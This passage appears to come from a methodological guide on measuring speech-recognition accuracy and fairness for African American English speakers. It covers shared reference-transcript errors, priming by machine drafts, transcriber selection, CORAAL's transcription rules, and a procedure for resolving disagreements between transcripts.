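Foody (2023), in *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics*, describes the same pattern for yes-or-no classifications such as medical tests. Reference errors that are independent of the classifier's errors make it look worse than it is, and strongly correlated ones make it look better. Foody's simulations produced a high score for a classifier with no more skill than a coin toss. The formula also applies to speech, but the sizes of these effects don't carry over. When there are only two possible answers, two wrong answers always match, but a transcriber and an AI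 can mishear the same word in different ways.

### Why AI systems share reference errors

An AI and a transcriber can make the same error without any contact between them. If both rely on mainstream grammar, both will favor "Ben" over a stressed "been" before "got transferred". The independent system in the table therefore gives too optimistic a picture of errors with dialect.

Training adds to the problem because a speech model should pick up mainly the systematic errors in its training transcripts, which affect dialect speakers. It can't learn the random slips, because nothing in the audio predicts them. But if the transcribers regularly type "Ben" for stressed "been", training rewards the model for writing "Ben". If the same transcribers write the test references, the test also counts "Ben" as correct.

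Of the six versions compared in *Quantification of stylistic differences in human- and ASR-produced transcripts*, the two most alike both came from the transcription company Rev. Its human transcribers produced one, and its ASR system, which was trained on work by the same pool of transcribers, produced the other. Under Rev's style guide, transcribers are supposed to follow English grammar conventions while keeping "the integrity of what was spoken", which leaves it unclear whether "he working" should stay as it is. Much of the similarity is a matter of style, such as whether to keep fillers and repetitions. A relatively large share of the remaining differences involved African American English (AAE) grammar, so the system hadn't simply learned to treat dialect as the transcribers did.

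Lebryk, Ayllon and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models*, directly counted how often each of 11 openly available ASR models reproduced errors in the reference transcripts. They used VoxPopuli, a public test set of European Parliament speeches whose references often leave out an audible "thank you" before "Mr President". They counted a reference error wherever four ASR models unanimously contradicted the reference. This gave 1,113 errors, affecting roughly 3% of the reference's words. A set of human corrections also included 93% of these errors.

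The six best-scoring models, with WERs of 5.4% to 5.8%, reproduced between 18% and 30% of the reference errors. No model with a WER of 6.5% or more reproduced over 10%. Reproducing 30% of the errors instead of 10% lowers WER by about 0.6 points (3% × 0.2), most of the gap between 5.8% and 6.5%. The leading models may well be better at transcription too, but this test set is a poor way to measure that.

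None of the models came close to repeating half the errors, so the faulty reference still made all of them look worse than they were, though to different degrees. That may not hold for dialect. The method finds a reference error only if all four AI models on the panel avoid it, so it would miss the errors that AI systems share most. For example, if every model wrote "Ben", the error would go unnoticed.

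The leading models could often transcribe the disputed words correctly. When a generic synthetic voice read the same text, many of them reproduced fewer of the reference errors. For five models, adding ordinary conversation to the end of the original recording had a similar effect. Lebryk and colleagues conclude that such models respond to the characteristic sound of the test recordings. Fresh recordings therefore give some protection against this kind of shared error, but none against words that people and AI mishear for the same reason.

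Correcting a reference and scoring the same systems again also shows the effect. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI systems, did this for its benchmark *AA-WER v2.0* (2026). Its staff corrected the references for part of VoxPopuli by hand, and the average WER fell by 3.5 percentage points. On a set of company earnings calls, it fell by 5.6 points. These falls mean that most systems had been penalized for correct transcriptions. But on VoxPopuli, the WER of Google's Chirp 2 rose by 1.4 points while that of Rev's system fell by 5.4, a relative shift of 6.8 points. In the terms of the model, Chirp 2 had more overlap with the old reference than the old reference had errors. That overlap may come from a shared style. Some of the old references were tidied versions of what the speakers said, and a system that tidies speech in the same way would have a higher WER after the correction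 even if it had misheard nothing.

McNamara, del Río Fernández and colleagues (2024), in *Style-agnostic evaluation of ASR using multiple reference transcripts*, scored systems against several references in deliberately different styles. They concluded that published WERs probably overstate content errors by a wide margin. That conclusion concerns ASR in general, and WERs may still understate errors for some groups of speakers.

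The reference and the AI can also share errors when the transcriber starts from a machine's draft. *StalePO* (2026) examines 24,220 passages that an older system had translated from English into Hindi and people had then corrected. The corrected versions were 2.3 times as likely to be closer to the old system's output as to a newer model's, because the editors fixed the drafts rather than translating from scratch. With such corrected drafts as references, automatic metrics ranked the systems in the wrong order. A transcript made by correcting ASR output probably favours that ASR system in the same way. Any errors the editor misses will appear in both the transcript and the system's output.

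### What happens to the gap between groups

The reference shifts each group's score by r − c − m. If the shift is the same for both groups, the measured gap between them is correct, however bad the reference is. *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise* (2020) proves a related result for yes-or-no decisions. When labels are wrong equally often in every group, a system that treats the groups equally according to those labels also treats them equally according to the correct labels. When the error rates differ by group, a system can appear to treat the groups equally when it doesn't.

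Suppose an AI really gets 15% of words wrong for AAE speakers and 5% for mainstream speakers, a gap of 10 points. The reference is wrong on 17% and 3% of words. The table shows what the evaluator would measure, depending on how many of the reference's errors the AI repeats. (Its other errors fall on words that the reference has right.)

| Shared errors, AAE / mainstream | Measured error, AAE / mainstream | Measured gap |
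|---|---|---|
| 0% / 0% | 32% / 8% | 24 points |
| 8.5% / 1.5% | 15% / 5% | 10 points |
| 12% / 1% | 8% / 6% | 2 points |
| 14% / 1% | 4% / 6% | −2 points |

If the AI and the reference share no errors, the biased reference more than doubles the measured gap between the two groups. It could also create a gap for an AI with a 5% error rate for both groups, whose measured error rates would be 22% and 8%. If the AI and the reference share many errors, the gap nearly disappears, and if they share slightly more, the AI seems to do better with the group for which its true error rate is three times as high.

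A biased reference does not always make an AI look biased. An AI trained on transcripts by the same people who wrote the reference would share many of the reference's errors and look fair, while one trained on good AAE transcripts would share few of them and look unfair. An evaluator who used the measured gap to choose between the two would pick the AI whose developers had taken less care over the dialect.

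An experiment with images shows a gap in accuracy between men and women moving the wrong way. In *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*, Parikh, Frank and colleagues (2026) trained models to outline regions in photographs of faces. They left the men's reference outlines unchanged and shrank the outlines in a chosen share of the photographs of women. Because they had kept the original outlines, they could calculate both the gap an auditor would measure and the true one. They measured accuracy by overlap, the area two outlines share as a percentage of the total area they cover together.

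| Share of women's outlines shrunk | Measured gap between men and women | True gap |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 11.4 points | 5.5 points |
| 75% | 10.0 points | 17.0 points |

An auditor would have seen a slight improvement while the true gap tripled. With half the outlines shrunk, the model probably still drew fairly accurate outlines for women and scored lower wherever the reference was wrong. With three-quarters shrunk, it had probably learned to draw the smaller outlines, so it agreed with the faulty reference. When half the outlines were enlarged instead, the measured gap was again exaggerated, at 8.28 points compared with a true gap of 1.65.

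The numbers don't transfer to speech, because a transcribed word is either right or wrong, while an outline can be slightly off, and because the researchers introduced the errors themselves. But the same mechanism applies wherever the references contain a systematic error for one group and the model can tell the groups apart and learn the error. An AAE speaker's voice and grammar give a speech model plenty of cues.

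Parikh and colleagues also tried to detect the faulty outlines by looking for places where a model confidently disagreed with them. The method worked for moderate bias but weakened when all the women's outlines were wrong, because the model had learned the error. An evaluator who uses ASR output to look for mistakes in a reference is likely to miss errors that the ASR model has also learned.

### Lessons from other biased labels

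Most standard measures of fairness assume the labels in the test data are correct. Bakalar, Barreto and colleagues (2021) describe fairness testing at Facebook in *Fairness On The Ground*. They remark that researchers often acknowledge in their papers that labels may be biased but rarely measure the bias.

Some measures withstand certain kinds of bias. Liao and Naghizadeh (2022), in *Social Bias Meets Data Bias*, consider a firm, such as a lender, that learns whom to accept from past decisions. Suppose that earlier decision-makers wrongly marked some qualified members of a disadvantaged group as unqualified, at random. The firm then trains its own rule on these records and requires it to be fair in one of several ways:

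| What the rule makes equal between groups | Is it still equal in truth? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants accepted (demographic parity) | Yes | It doesn't depend on who is marked as qualified |
| Share of qualified applicants accepted (true positive parity) | Yes | Those still marked as qualified are a random sample of the qualified |
| Share of unqualified applicants accepted (false positive parity) | No | The "unqualified" now include qualified people |
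| Both of the last two shares (equalised odds) | Not in general | Half of the requirement fails |

One experiment with US credit scores lowered the recorded repayment rates of black borrowers and trained decision rules on the altered data. The difference between groups in false positives rose to about 0.04, from below 0.01 with unbiased data, while demographic parity and true positive parity held. The biased records still did harm, because they led the lender to set a higher threshold for both groups. Which parity measures hold also depends on the kind of bias. If the earlier decision-makers had instead marked unqualified members of the advantaged group as qualified, false positive parity would hold and true positive parity generally would not. An auditor therefore has to know what kind of errors the labels contain before choosing a measure that withstands them.

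WER has no such protection, since it compares every word with its label. An evaluator could imitate true positive parity by looking only at places where the reference has a stressed "been" and counting how often the AI has it too. If the transcribers never wrote it by mistake and missed it at random, the result would be right even if they missed most instances. But transcribers presumably catch the clearest instances, which are probably also the easiest for the AI. The result would then overstate the AI's accuracy, as would any test that keeps only the sentences the transcribers handled well.

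Even random errors in a reference can distort a comparison. *Quantifying and Mitigating the Impact of Label Errors on Model Disparity Metrics* (Adebayo, Hall and colleagues, 2023) kept trained models fixed and reversed up to 30% of the test labels at random. It measured the effect on calibration, which is whether predictions made with, say, 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. In one income-prediction task, reversing 10% of the labels changed the calibration error by at least 20%. In every dataset, the error changed by a larger percentage for the smallest group than for the largest. Speech test sets often contain few AAE speakers, so their scores may be less stable even where the reference is equally good for everyone. The result applies most directly to the confidence scores that some ASR systems attach to words, and its percentages are a poor guide to changes in WER. Random errors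 are also milder than systematic ones, because no model can have learned to reproduce them.

Collecting more data, the usual remedy for a poorly served group, may not help much if the new data has the same faults. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) reported experiments in which wrong training labels for a disadvantaged group harmed fairness considerably more than having few examples of the group did. This gives a speech developer with a limited budget a reason to correct existing AAE transcripts before ordering more from the same transcribers. The experiments concerned yes-or-no predictions, though, so the result could differ for speech.

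A reference can also make a gap look more certain than it is. In *False Confidence*, Juni, Feragen and Parikh (2026) tested a model that outlines bones and discs in neck scans. They scored its outlines for 76 scans twice, once against outlines that radiologists had checked and once against the output of a second model trained on many of the same examples. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the model scored 0.897 against the radiologist-checked outlines and 0.973 against the second model's output.

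The difference between age groups also shrank, from 2.7 points out of 100 to 0.6. Yet 11 of the 63 statistical tests for differences between groups were significant, all of them for age, compared with none when the expert reference was used. The scores within each group were about four times less spread out, so even a trivial difference could be statistically significant. In speech, a reference made by correcting ASR output could have the same effect on the scores of a related system. Evaluators should therefore report the size of a gap as well as its significance.

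Juni and colleagues suggest treating it as a warning sign when scores are both much higher and much more uniform against the cheap reference than against an expert one. To check for this in speech transcription, an evaluator needs at least some transcripts by people who know the dialect and have not seen the AI's output.

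## Making a reference transcript for dialect speech

To make a reference transcript for dialect speech, an evaluator has to decide where the correct words will come from, who will write them down, and whether the transcribers may start from a machine's draft. The transcribers also need rules for spelling dialect and marking unintelligible speech. The decision about drafts needs the most care, because drafts save a lot of work and their harm is hard to see in the finished transcript.

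### Where the right words come from

A known script is less suitable for testing ASR than for testing transcribers, because ASR systems make fewer errors on read speech than on conversation. According to Harrington and colleagues, the best systems on the Open ASR Leaderboard get around 2% of words wrong in read speech but 5–12% in spontaneous speech. A test using only scripted speech would therefore make most systems look much more accurate than they are in use.

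Recordings of spontaneous speech avoid this problem, but then nobody has a list of the right words. Speakers can sometimes help by correcting the transcript. The Margaret Walker Center's *OH Transcription Style Guide* (2024), for oral histories at Jackson State University, includes instructions for narrators who edit their own transcripts. Speakers know best what they meant, so they can settle whether "been" was a man's name, but they are less reliable about their exact words. Someone whose teachers called "he working" bad English may well change it to "he's working", and the transcript would then show what the speaker would like to have said.

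It is safer to ask the speaker about the meaning ("When did he get transferred?") soon after the recording, without showing them a draft first. This is usually impossible with old recordings, such as the 1968 interviews in the Corpus of Regional African American Language (CORAAL), a public collection.

For most evaluations, evaluators should mainly use spontaneous speech and, where possible, ask the speakers about doubtful passages. A few scripted recordings are still worth adding, because evaluators can count the transcribers' own errors with certainty only in those recordings.

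### Choosing the transcribers

Neither certification nor race reliably predicted accuracy in the Philadelphia experiment, and Walker found that professional transcription services also had trouble with Black English. Other common ways of choosing transcribers are not much better. *AppTek Call-Center Dialogues* (2026), a set of test recordings in several English accents, used 85 professional annotators who had to be either native English speakers or demonstrably familiar with the accent, so a native speaker who had never heard the accent would qualify.

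Some transcription companies let customers specify the speaker's accent. For *Quantification of stylistic differences in human- and ASR-produced transcripts*, the researchers ordered transcripts of the same recordings from Rev twice, once with the tag "Other African American". They hoped the tag would bring in transcribers who knew the dialect better. But the two versions were more alike than any other pair of human transcripts, and some of the same people may have worked on both.

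Testing candidates is a better way to choose transcribers. *A Recorded Debating Dataset* (2017) describes a test in which candidates transcribed the same speeches. The researchers compared the transcripts in pairs and listened again wherever two differed. They then scored the candidates against the corrected transcripts and accepted nine who were at least 98% accurate. For dialect, it is safer to score candidates against a known script, because if they all made the same mistake, such as writing "Ben", comparing their transcripts would not reveal it.

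The pass mark should apply to the dialect sentences separately. If a fifth of the words in the test are in AAE sentences, a candidate who gets 10% of those words wrong and everything else right still scores 98% overall. Each important construction should also come up several times. Someone who guesses between "been" and "Ben" has a 50% chance of getting one sentence right, but only a 3% chance of getting five right (0.5⁵ ≈ 0.03).

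### The case for correcting a draft

Harrington and colleagues cite an estimate that transcribing a recording takes four to ten times its length. Ten hours of test recordings would therefore take 40 to 100 hours to transcribe, and a second independent transcript would double that.

Starting from a machine draft can reduce transcription time. The makers of the debating dataset found that correcting ASR output could halve the time without lowering quality, though they warned that careless or inexperienced transcribers might leave the machine's mistakes in. *A Practitioner's Guide to Building ASR Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2025) reports that correcting drafts of 68 hours of Scottish Gaelic was 50% faster than transcribing from scratch. The saving was smaller in *Automatic Speech Recognition for Documenting Endangered Languages* (2026), which tested one annotator on less than four minutes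 of speech in Ikema, an endangered language of southern Japan. The annotator took 9 minutes 43 seconds with a draft and 11 minutes 36 seconds without one, a saving of 16%.

Some evidence also suggests that starting from a draft improves accuracy. *Manual Post-editing of Automatically Transcribed Speeches from the Icelandic Parliament* (2018) cites an earlier study in which corrected drafts were both quicker to make and more accurate than transcripts made from scratch. But in *Is Semi-Automatic Transcription Useful in Corpus Creation?* (2026), Simonotti, Pannitto and colleagues had 11 expert and novice transcribers work on the same Italian conversations with and without drafts. The drafts could speed up the work, but they did not consistently make it more accurate.

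Accuracy seems to be about the same with or without a machine draft, but a similar number of errors doesn't by itself justify using drafts, because a person correcting a draft leaves in some of the machine's errors.

### How a draft changes what people hear

Priming occurs when seeing a transcript or learning the context makes a listener hear the suggested words. *Injustice Arising from the Unnoticed Power of Priming* (Fraser and Kinoshita, 2021) measured it with a recording from a New Zealand murder case. A man had phoned to say he had found his family dead, and the call contained four seconds of heavy breathing. While digitising the call for a retrial in 2009, a police officer thought he heard "I shot the prick". Phonetics experts on both sides agreed he was wrong. The court had the four seconds cut, and the jury found the man not guilty.

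Fraser and Kinoshita played part of the call to 50 students, who could replay it as often as they liked. At first, the researchers gave them no suggestion about the breathing. None of the students heard the officer's phrase, about a third heard "I can't breathe", and 19 heard no words. The researchers then told them that some people heard one of these phrases, and later that some people heard the other. Half the students got the officer's phrase first and half got it second, and about half of each group accepted it. By the end, only 6 students still heard no words.

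Hearing the recording without a transcript first did not protect the students from the false suggestion, and neither did seeing a more plausible alternative. Of the students who were shown "I can't breathe" first, 84% accepted it, compared with 68% of those who had already seen the officer's phrase. Fraser and Kinoshita conclude that a false suggestion can distract people from a better one. With 25 students in each group, the difference is 21 against 17, which could easily be chance, but a larger experiment in 2011 found a difference in the same direction.

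The main result is stronger, but it probably overstates what happens with ordinary speech. Listeners can imagine words in heavy breathing far more easily than in a clear interview. The students also had to say only whether the man "might have said" the phrase, which is easier than writing the words down unprompted. But Fraser (2018), in *'Assisting' listeners to hear words that aren't there*, found that a very high proportion of listeners heard a made-up phrase in another indistinct recording after it was suggested to them. And a draft transcript with "Ben" for a stressed "been" could mislead people even when the recording is good, because "Ben" fits the sound.

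Harrington and Tompkinson presented a pilot study in July 2026 that is closer to an evaluator's situation. They had people review ASR transcripts of interviews with good sound. Harrington and colleagues report that the reviewers did not consistently find the errors, and that fewer than half corrected the wrong place names and pronouns. Their short account mentions no group that transcribed the interviews from scratch, so we can't tell how many of the errors the reviewers would have made without the ASR transcripts.

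Harrington, Wormald and Buckley made the reference for their own study by correcting CrisperWhisper's draft one after another, and Harrington then went through it several more times. The recordings were clear, with one speaker at a time and a microphone worn at the neck. All three are linguists, yet they report missing several of the software's errors in the early rounds, and they say that extensive phonetic training did not necessarily protect them from being primed by the draft. Later rounds caught those errors, but nobody knows how many remain. Their detailed analysis of the software's errors therefore probably leaves out some of the most convincing ones.

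The effort of making corrections also affects how many errors people fix. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) found that people checking an AI's suggested annotations, though not of speech, made fewer corrections when they had to supply the right answer themselves. People who were more sceptical of AI overlooked fewer of its errors. Typing a correction into a transcript takes the same kind of extra effort. In *Communication Access Real-Time Translation Through Collaborative Correction of Automatic Speech Recognition* (2025), groups corrected captions together during live speech and reduced the WER from 9.3% to 6.2%, so about two-thirds of the errors remained. People who can stop and replay a recording should do better.

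### How a corrected draft changes the score

Suppose an editor fixes some of the draft's errors and adds none. All the errors left in the reference are then also in the ASR transcript, word for word. In the model of shared errors, this means that r, c and m are equal, so

measured error = a + r − c − m = a − r

When an editor makes the reference transcript by correcting the system's own output, the system's word error rate (WER) is the share of words the editor corrected. The system scores better when the editor corrects less, and its WER is zero if the editor saves the output without listening to the recording.

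The effect differs between groups if the editor knows one dialect better than the other. In this invented example, the editor catches five of the draft's errors per hundred words for both groups:

| Speakers | AI's true error rate | Errors the editor leaves in | Measured error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 6% | 1% | 5% |
| AAE | 15% | 10% | 5% |

The AI makes two and a half times as many errors for AAE speakers, but the measured gap is zero. Suppose a competing system gets 9% of the AAE speakers' words wrong, and 3 points of that repeat errors in the reference, which has a 10% error rate. Its measured error rate is then 9% + 10% − 2 × 3% = 13%, so it appears much worse than the first system although it is much more accurate for these speakers.

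Using a draft transcript from a system outside the test helps, because the reference is then not based on any tested system's output. But systems trained on similar transcripts tend to make similar mistakes, so the draft may still favour some of the tested systems.

For a test of dialect speech, transcribers should work from scratch rather than correct a draft. Fraser and Kinoshita reach the same conclusion about indistinct recordings used in court, arguing that later expert review can't make a police transcript reliable. Drafts make more sense for training data, as in the Gaelic project, because developers need hundreds of hours of it. An evaluator can learn a good deal from ten hours.

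Software can still help after the people have finished. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project that classified written text, annotators saw the AI's answer only after giving their own, and the AI found some examples they had overlooked. *AppTek Call-Center Dialogues* used no automatic drafts, but afterwards ran a speech recogniser that departed from the human transcript only when the sound or the wording strongly favoured different words, and sent the 10% of segments with the most suspicious differences back for another check. This should find skipped lines and typing errors, but probably not "Ben" written for "been". The reviewer should see which segment to check but not the software's version of it.

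Having a language model tidy up the transcript is a worse idea. *Text-Only LLM Correctors Break Correct Transcripts* (2026) tested models that corrected ASR drafts without hearing the recording. In one set of tests, they changed 13–32% of the error-free drafts, depending on the recordings. With access to the audio, the figure was 1–3%. Some of the changes affected only spelling, and some of the recordings had few error-free drafts. Still, a model that can't hear the speaker can rely only on how probable the words are, which puts AAE at a disadvantage.

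If the budget only allows for corrected drafts, the evaluator can still estimate how many errors the editors miss. Before editing starts, the evaluator puts 50 plausible mistakes into correct parts of the draft. If the editors find 30 of these, they are catching 60%. If they also fix 90 of the machine's own errors, the draft probably had about 150 (90 / 0.6), and about 60 remain. The estimate depends on the planted mistakes being as hard to notice as the real ones. Replacing "Mark sister" with "wallets", for example, would be far too easy to notice.

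### How CORAAL was transcribed

CORAAL is a natural choice for an evaluator who can't commission new transcripts. It had over 220 speakers in the 2023 version, according to ORAAL (2023), the project that publishes it. Kendall and Farrington (2018), in *CORAAL User Guide*, describe three rounds of work on each recording:

1. An undergraduate research assistant transcribed it.
2. A graduate student in linguistics listened to the whole recording while reading the transcript, and corrected it.
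3. The team marked names and other private details for removal and cleaned up remaining inconsistencies.

The team already had old transcripts for some of the 1960s interviews, but they retyped everything and consulted the old versions only for spellings and for words they could not make out. The team knew AAE and could listen to entire interviews, while the commercial transcribers in the comparison of six versions each got only a section. Hearing a speaker for forty minutes makes a transcriber more likely to know details that help identify unclear words, such as that the speaker has a friend called Ben.

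This is better than what most test sets have, but the three rounds were not independent. The graduate student read the first transcript while listening, so it could have influenced what they heard. The last round of editing was mainly a check for consistent spelling, according to Kendall and Farrington's chapter in *The Open Handbook of Linguistic Data Management* (2022). In practice, most words had one transcriber and one reviewer. The descriptions of the rounds mention no test of how well the assistants knew the dialect.

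Kendall and Farrington expect some disagreement about the accuracy of their transcripts, doubt that a recording has a single correct transcript, and say they aimed to make the recordings easy to search rather than to produce "an exact, textually accurate representation of the speech". They have also corrected the transcripts since publication. In April 2018, for example, they changed "this that and a third" to "this that and the third" in four places. Evaluators should therefore state which version they used and check a sample of it before treating it as correct.

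### Rules for spelling dialect

Without written rules, one transcriber will write "he working" and another "he's working" for the same sounds. Kendall and Farrington's rule is to keep the speaker's grammar but generally not to spell out the accent. They make exceptions for some common reduced forms:

| What the speaker says | What the transcriber writes |
|---|---|
| "We was" | we was |
| "They kids", for "their kids" | they kids |
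| "Workin" | working |
| A shortened "trying to" or "fixing to" | tryna, finna |
| "Talmbout", for "talking about" | talking about |
| "Name Bill" or "named Bill", when grammar and accent could both explain a missing "d" | named Bill |

The last rule gives consistent transcripts, but it always favours mainstream grammar. An AI that standardises everything will match the reference each time, while one that writes exactly what it hears will sometimes be marked wrong. Transcribers should mark where they applied the rule so that the evaluator can accept either form. The evaluator must also decide which spellings to score as equal. Treating "gonna" and "going to" as the same is harmless, but "tryna" should stay separate from "trying to" because the two can differ in meaning. Transcribers should also note when "been" is stressed, and keep the note separate from the text so that the scoring program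 doesn't count it as a word.

Leaving out the accent is sensible for a transcript of words but causes trouble if someone later works out the sounds from the spelling. Saha, Bao and Patwari (2026), in *Evaluating Bias in Phoneme-Based Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, tested two systems that transcribe speech as phonetic symbols instead of ordinary words. They used CORAAL among other recordings, and made their references with software that converted the written transcripts into phonetic symbols without using the audio. If an AAE speaker pronounces "death" like "deaf", the CORAAL transcript has "death", and the software supplies the sounds of the standard pronunciation. A system that correctly writes the "f" is then marked wrong on one of the word's three sounds.

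Saha and colleagues acknowledge that the conversion can be incorrect or oversimplified. They also calculate a more lenient score that ignores substitutions between similar sounds. This may keep some dialect pronunciations from counting as errors, but it also ignores cases where the system really misheard one of those sounds as another. Omitted sounds still count as errors, even when the speaker didn't pronounce them, as when someone says "missed" without the final "t". To measure how well such systems handle AAE, somebody would have to transcribe the sounds by ear.

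Transcribers need a rule for slurs because some of the Philadelphia reporters replaced the n-word even when they had heard it correctly. The Margaret Walker Center's guide has separate entries for the word and for AAE. For a test reference, transcribers should write whatever the speaker said, and anyone unwilling to write a slur should be able to decline the recording. If the reference replaces the word, an AI that transcribes it correctly will be marked wrong, and readers will misunderstand some AAE sentences in which the speaker used it to mean "I". If the evaluator wants to publish the transcripts without the word, a program can mask it afterwards in a copy.

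### Speech nobody can make out

Transcribers who have to fill every gap will guess, and the AI is then scored against the guess. Kendall and Farrington let transcribers put their best guess at uncertain words between slashes. If they have no guess, they write "unintelligible" or "inaudible" between the slashes, or a question mark per syllable for one or two syllables. The evaluator should also make sure that transcribers don't lose pay for leaving gaps. Fraser and Kinoshita's students were much less willing to say they heard no words after somebody had suggested some, which is another reason to keep drafts away from the people who decide what is unintelligible.

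The WER has to leave out passages marked unclear because nobody knows the right words in them. This can hide a difference between groups. Suppose transcribers who don't know AAE well mark 8% of the AAE speakers' words as unclear, and the AI gets 40% of those words wrong and 12% of the rest. The measured WER will be 12%, but the true rate is 14.2% (0.08 × 40% + 0.92 × 12%). A second person who has passed the dialect test should therefore try every gap without seeing the first person's guess. The evaluator should then report how much of each group's speech remains unclear and, ideally, how often the AI supplied words there without any sign of doubt.

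### An example

Suppose an AI transcribes a sentence from a recorded interview with an AAE speaker as "My cousin Ben called the police". The speaker may instead have said "My cousin been called the police", meaning that the cousin called them a long time ago. The speaker stressed the third word, but this doesn't settle it, because people often stress names as well.

The interview has no script, so the evaluator gives all of it to two transcribers who got stressed "been" right in the screening test. They work separately and don't see the AI's version or the police file, because finding a Ben in the file could prime them to hear the name. One writes "been". The other can't decide and puts both "been" and "Ben" between slashes. Elsewhere in the interview the speaker calls the cousin "she", which makes "Ben" unlikely but does not rule it out.

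The evaluator then phones the speaker and asks, "Who called the police, and when?" The speaker answers that Keisha had called them two days before they came. If the speaker had been unreachable, the evaluator would have kept both readings and left that word out of every system's score.

Neither transcriber can hear the "d" in "called". They write it anyway, following CORAAL's rule, with a note that "call" is also acceptable, and they record separately that "been" is stressed. The reference is now "My cousin been called the police", and the AI has one error in six words, a WER of 17%. If the transcribers had started from the AI's draft and kept "Ben", the AI's WER would have been zero.

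## What to do when reference transcripts disagree

An evaluator can call a speaker to check one word, but not every word on which two transcribers differ. When professionals transcribed ten hours of African American English (AAE) interviews several times, their transcripts differed from one another by 10–20%, or about 10,000 to 20,000 of roughly 100,000 words. Most evaluators pick one transcript and never see the others, so they don't know how much the AI's score depends on that choice.

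### Six transcripts of the same interviews

The 10–20% comes from *Quantification of stylistic differences in human- and ASR-produced transcripts*, in which Annika Heuser, Tyler Kendall and colleagues compared six transcripts of 27 CORAAL recordings. People made four of them: CORAAL's own, two from Rev (one with the "Other African American" tag), and one from Amberscript, another transcription company. The researchers asked both companies for verbatim transcripts, which keep fillers, repetitions and false starts. The two machine transcripts came from Rev's speech recognition system and OpenAI's Whisper large-v2.

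The researchers calculated the word error rate (WER) between each pair of transcripts, treating one as the reference and the other as the output to be graded. Among the human transcripts, the two from Rev were the closest, at about 10%. CORAAL's and Amberscript's were the furthest apart, at about 20%, largely because one had many words that the other lacked. The ASR systems' WER varied by about five points depending on which human transcript was the reference, and both systems did worst against Amberscript's.

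Heuser and colleagues then wrote automatic tests for three possible reasons why two transcripts might differ:

| Reason | Example | Share of all differences |
|---|---|---|
| Verbatim style | Only one transcript has an "um", a repeated word or a false start | Largest of the three |
| Dialect grammar | "he working" in one, "he is working" in the other | Second |
| Reduced forms | "gonna" and "going to", "she'll" and "she will" | Very small |

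McNamara and colleagues, a team with five of the same members, report that the three together explain just under 30% of the differences. The rest could be typing errors, spelling variants, mishearings or styles that nobody tested for. A difference such as "Ben" in one transcript and "been" in another would probably be among the unexplained ones.

The tests also can't distinguish tidying from mishearing. If one transcript has "he working" and the other has "he's working", the second transcriber may have tidied the grammar, or the first may have missed a faint "s", and the researchers had no known script to check against. Heuser and colleagues expect CORAAL's version to be the most accurate because linguists who know AAE made it. That expectation is reasonable, but the study didn't test it. The researchers also couldn't test for features that spelling doesn't show, such as stressed "stay".

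Rev's system resembles the transcribers it learned from partly because they share a style, since verbatim-style differences made up a smaller share of the differences between their transcripts than for any other pair. Whisper left out more words than Rev's system, and verbatim-style differences made up a larger share of its differences from the other transcripts, as one would expect if its training transcripts were tidier.

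But Rev's system scored about as well against CORAAL's transcripts, which academics made, as against Rev's own. Whisper also did worst against Amberscript's, so part of the pattern may be that Amberscript's transcripts are unusual. On the other hand, the large share of grammar differences between Rev's system and Rev's untagged human transcript is weaker evidence against imitation than it looks. When two transcripts have fewer style differences, grammar differences make up a larger share of the total even if their number is the same. For example, ten grammar differences are 10% of 100 differences but 17% of 60.

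Both ASR systems are now old, and the five-point difference may be larger or smaller for current ones. The general effect doesn't depend on dialect. *Transcription Policy as a Latent Variable* (Wagner, Zusag and Thallinger, 2026) compared pairs of references that had the same content words, where only one of each pair kept the fillers, repetitions and false starts. The two differed by 3.7% WER for TED talks and by 12.1% for recorded meetings, so transcripts can differ this much without either transcriber having misheard anything. Whisper's WER on the talks was 5.7% or 7.3%, depending on the reference, although it missed 3.8% of the content words in both cases.

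### Sorting the disagreements

Someone has to listen to the audio to find out how many disagreements matter. The procedure below sorts each disagreement into one of four categories: acceptable style difference, standardising, mishearing or undecidable.

1. Line up the transcripts and treat each run of differing words as one disagreement. Harrington and colleagues give the example of "summer's", which an ASR system transcribed as "some of us". An ordinary WER calculation counts three errors there, but the system misheard one thing.
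2. Let a program set aside the differences that involve only fillers, repetitions or agreed spelling variants such as "gonna" and "going to". These are acceptable style differences, and the reference can list both versions as correct.
3. For the rest, have someone who has passed a dialect test listen to the passage and write down what they hear before they see either version. Otherwise the versions could prime them.
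4. If the listener heard dialect grammar and one transcript has mainstream grammar in its place, the transcriber standardised the sentence. Keep the spoken form in the reference.
5. If one transcript has other words that neither style nor grammar explains, treat them as a mishearing and correct them.
6. If the listener can't tell, ask a second tested listener, who also hears the passage first. If that doesn't settle it, mark the passage as undecidable and leave it out of every system's score.

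The listener should also record whether each difference changes the meaning. Harrington and colleagues make the same judgement about ASR errors, considering the surrounding conversation as well as the wrong word, and acknowledge that this judgement is partly subjective. Two people should therefore sort the same hundred or so disagreements separately, to see how often their choices differ.

Here are five pairs. The sentences are invented, apart from the one about the gun.

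| One transcript | The other | What the listener hears | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| I'm gonna call him | I'm going to call him | "gonna" | Style |
| They was outside | They were outside | "was" | Standardising, same meaning |
| He be at work | He is at work | "be" | Standardising, different meaning |
| I dropped to the ground | I dropped the gun | "to the groun" | Mishearing |
| I can see him from there | I can't see him from there | Either | Undecidable |

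Whether "they were" should count as an error depends on who will use the transcript. Someone searching interviews for a topic won't care, while a linguist or a lawyer may need the speaker's own words. Heuser and colleagues note that people disagree about which choices are merely style. The evaluator can avoid taking a side by reporting the WER both with and without the sentences that were standardised but kept their meaning. "He is at work" should count as an error either way, since the speaker was describing a habit.

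Fordham University's *Language Bias on Trial* describes a man who said "groun", without the final "d", while explaining how he took cover from gunfire. The transcriber wrote that he had a gun. Other mishearings are harmless, such as one mentioned by Harrington and colleagues in which software transcribed "something along those lines" as "something on those lines". The evaluator should still correct such a mistake if it occurs in a reference, because it would otherwise count against a system that correctly wrote "along".

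Resolving the last pair requires context. If the witness goes on to say "so I had to move closer", the word was almost certainly "can't", and the other transcript contains a mishearing. If nothing in the recording settles it, the passage stays undecidable. The listener shouldn't choose the version that better fits the rest of the case, because the transcript may later serve as evidence about those same facts.

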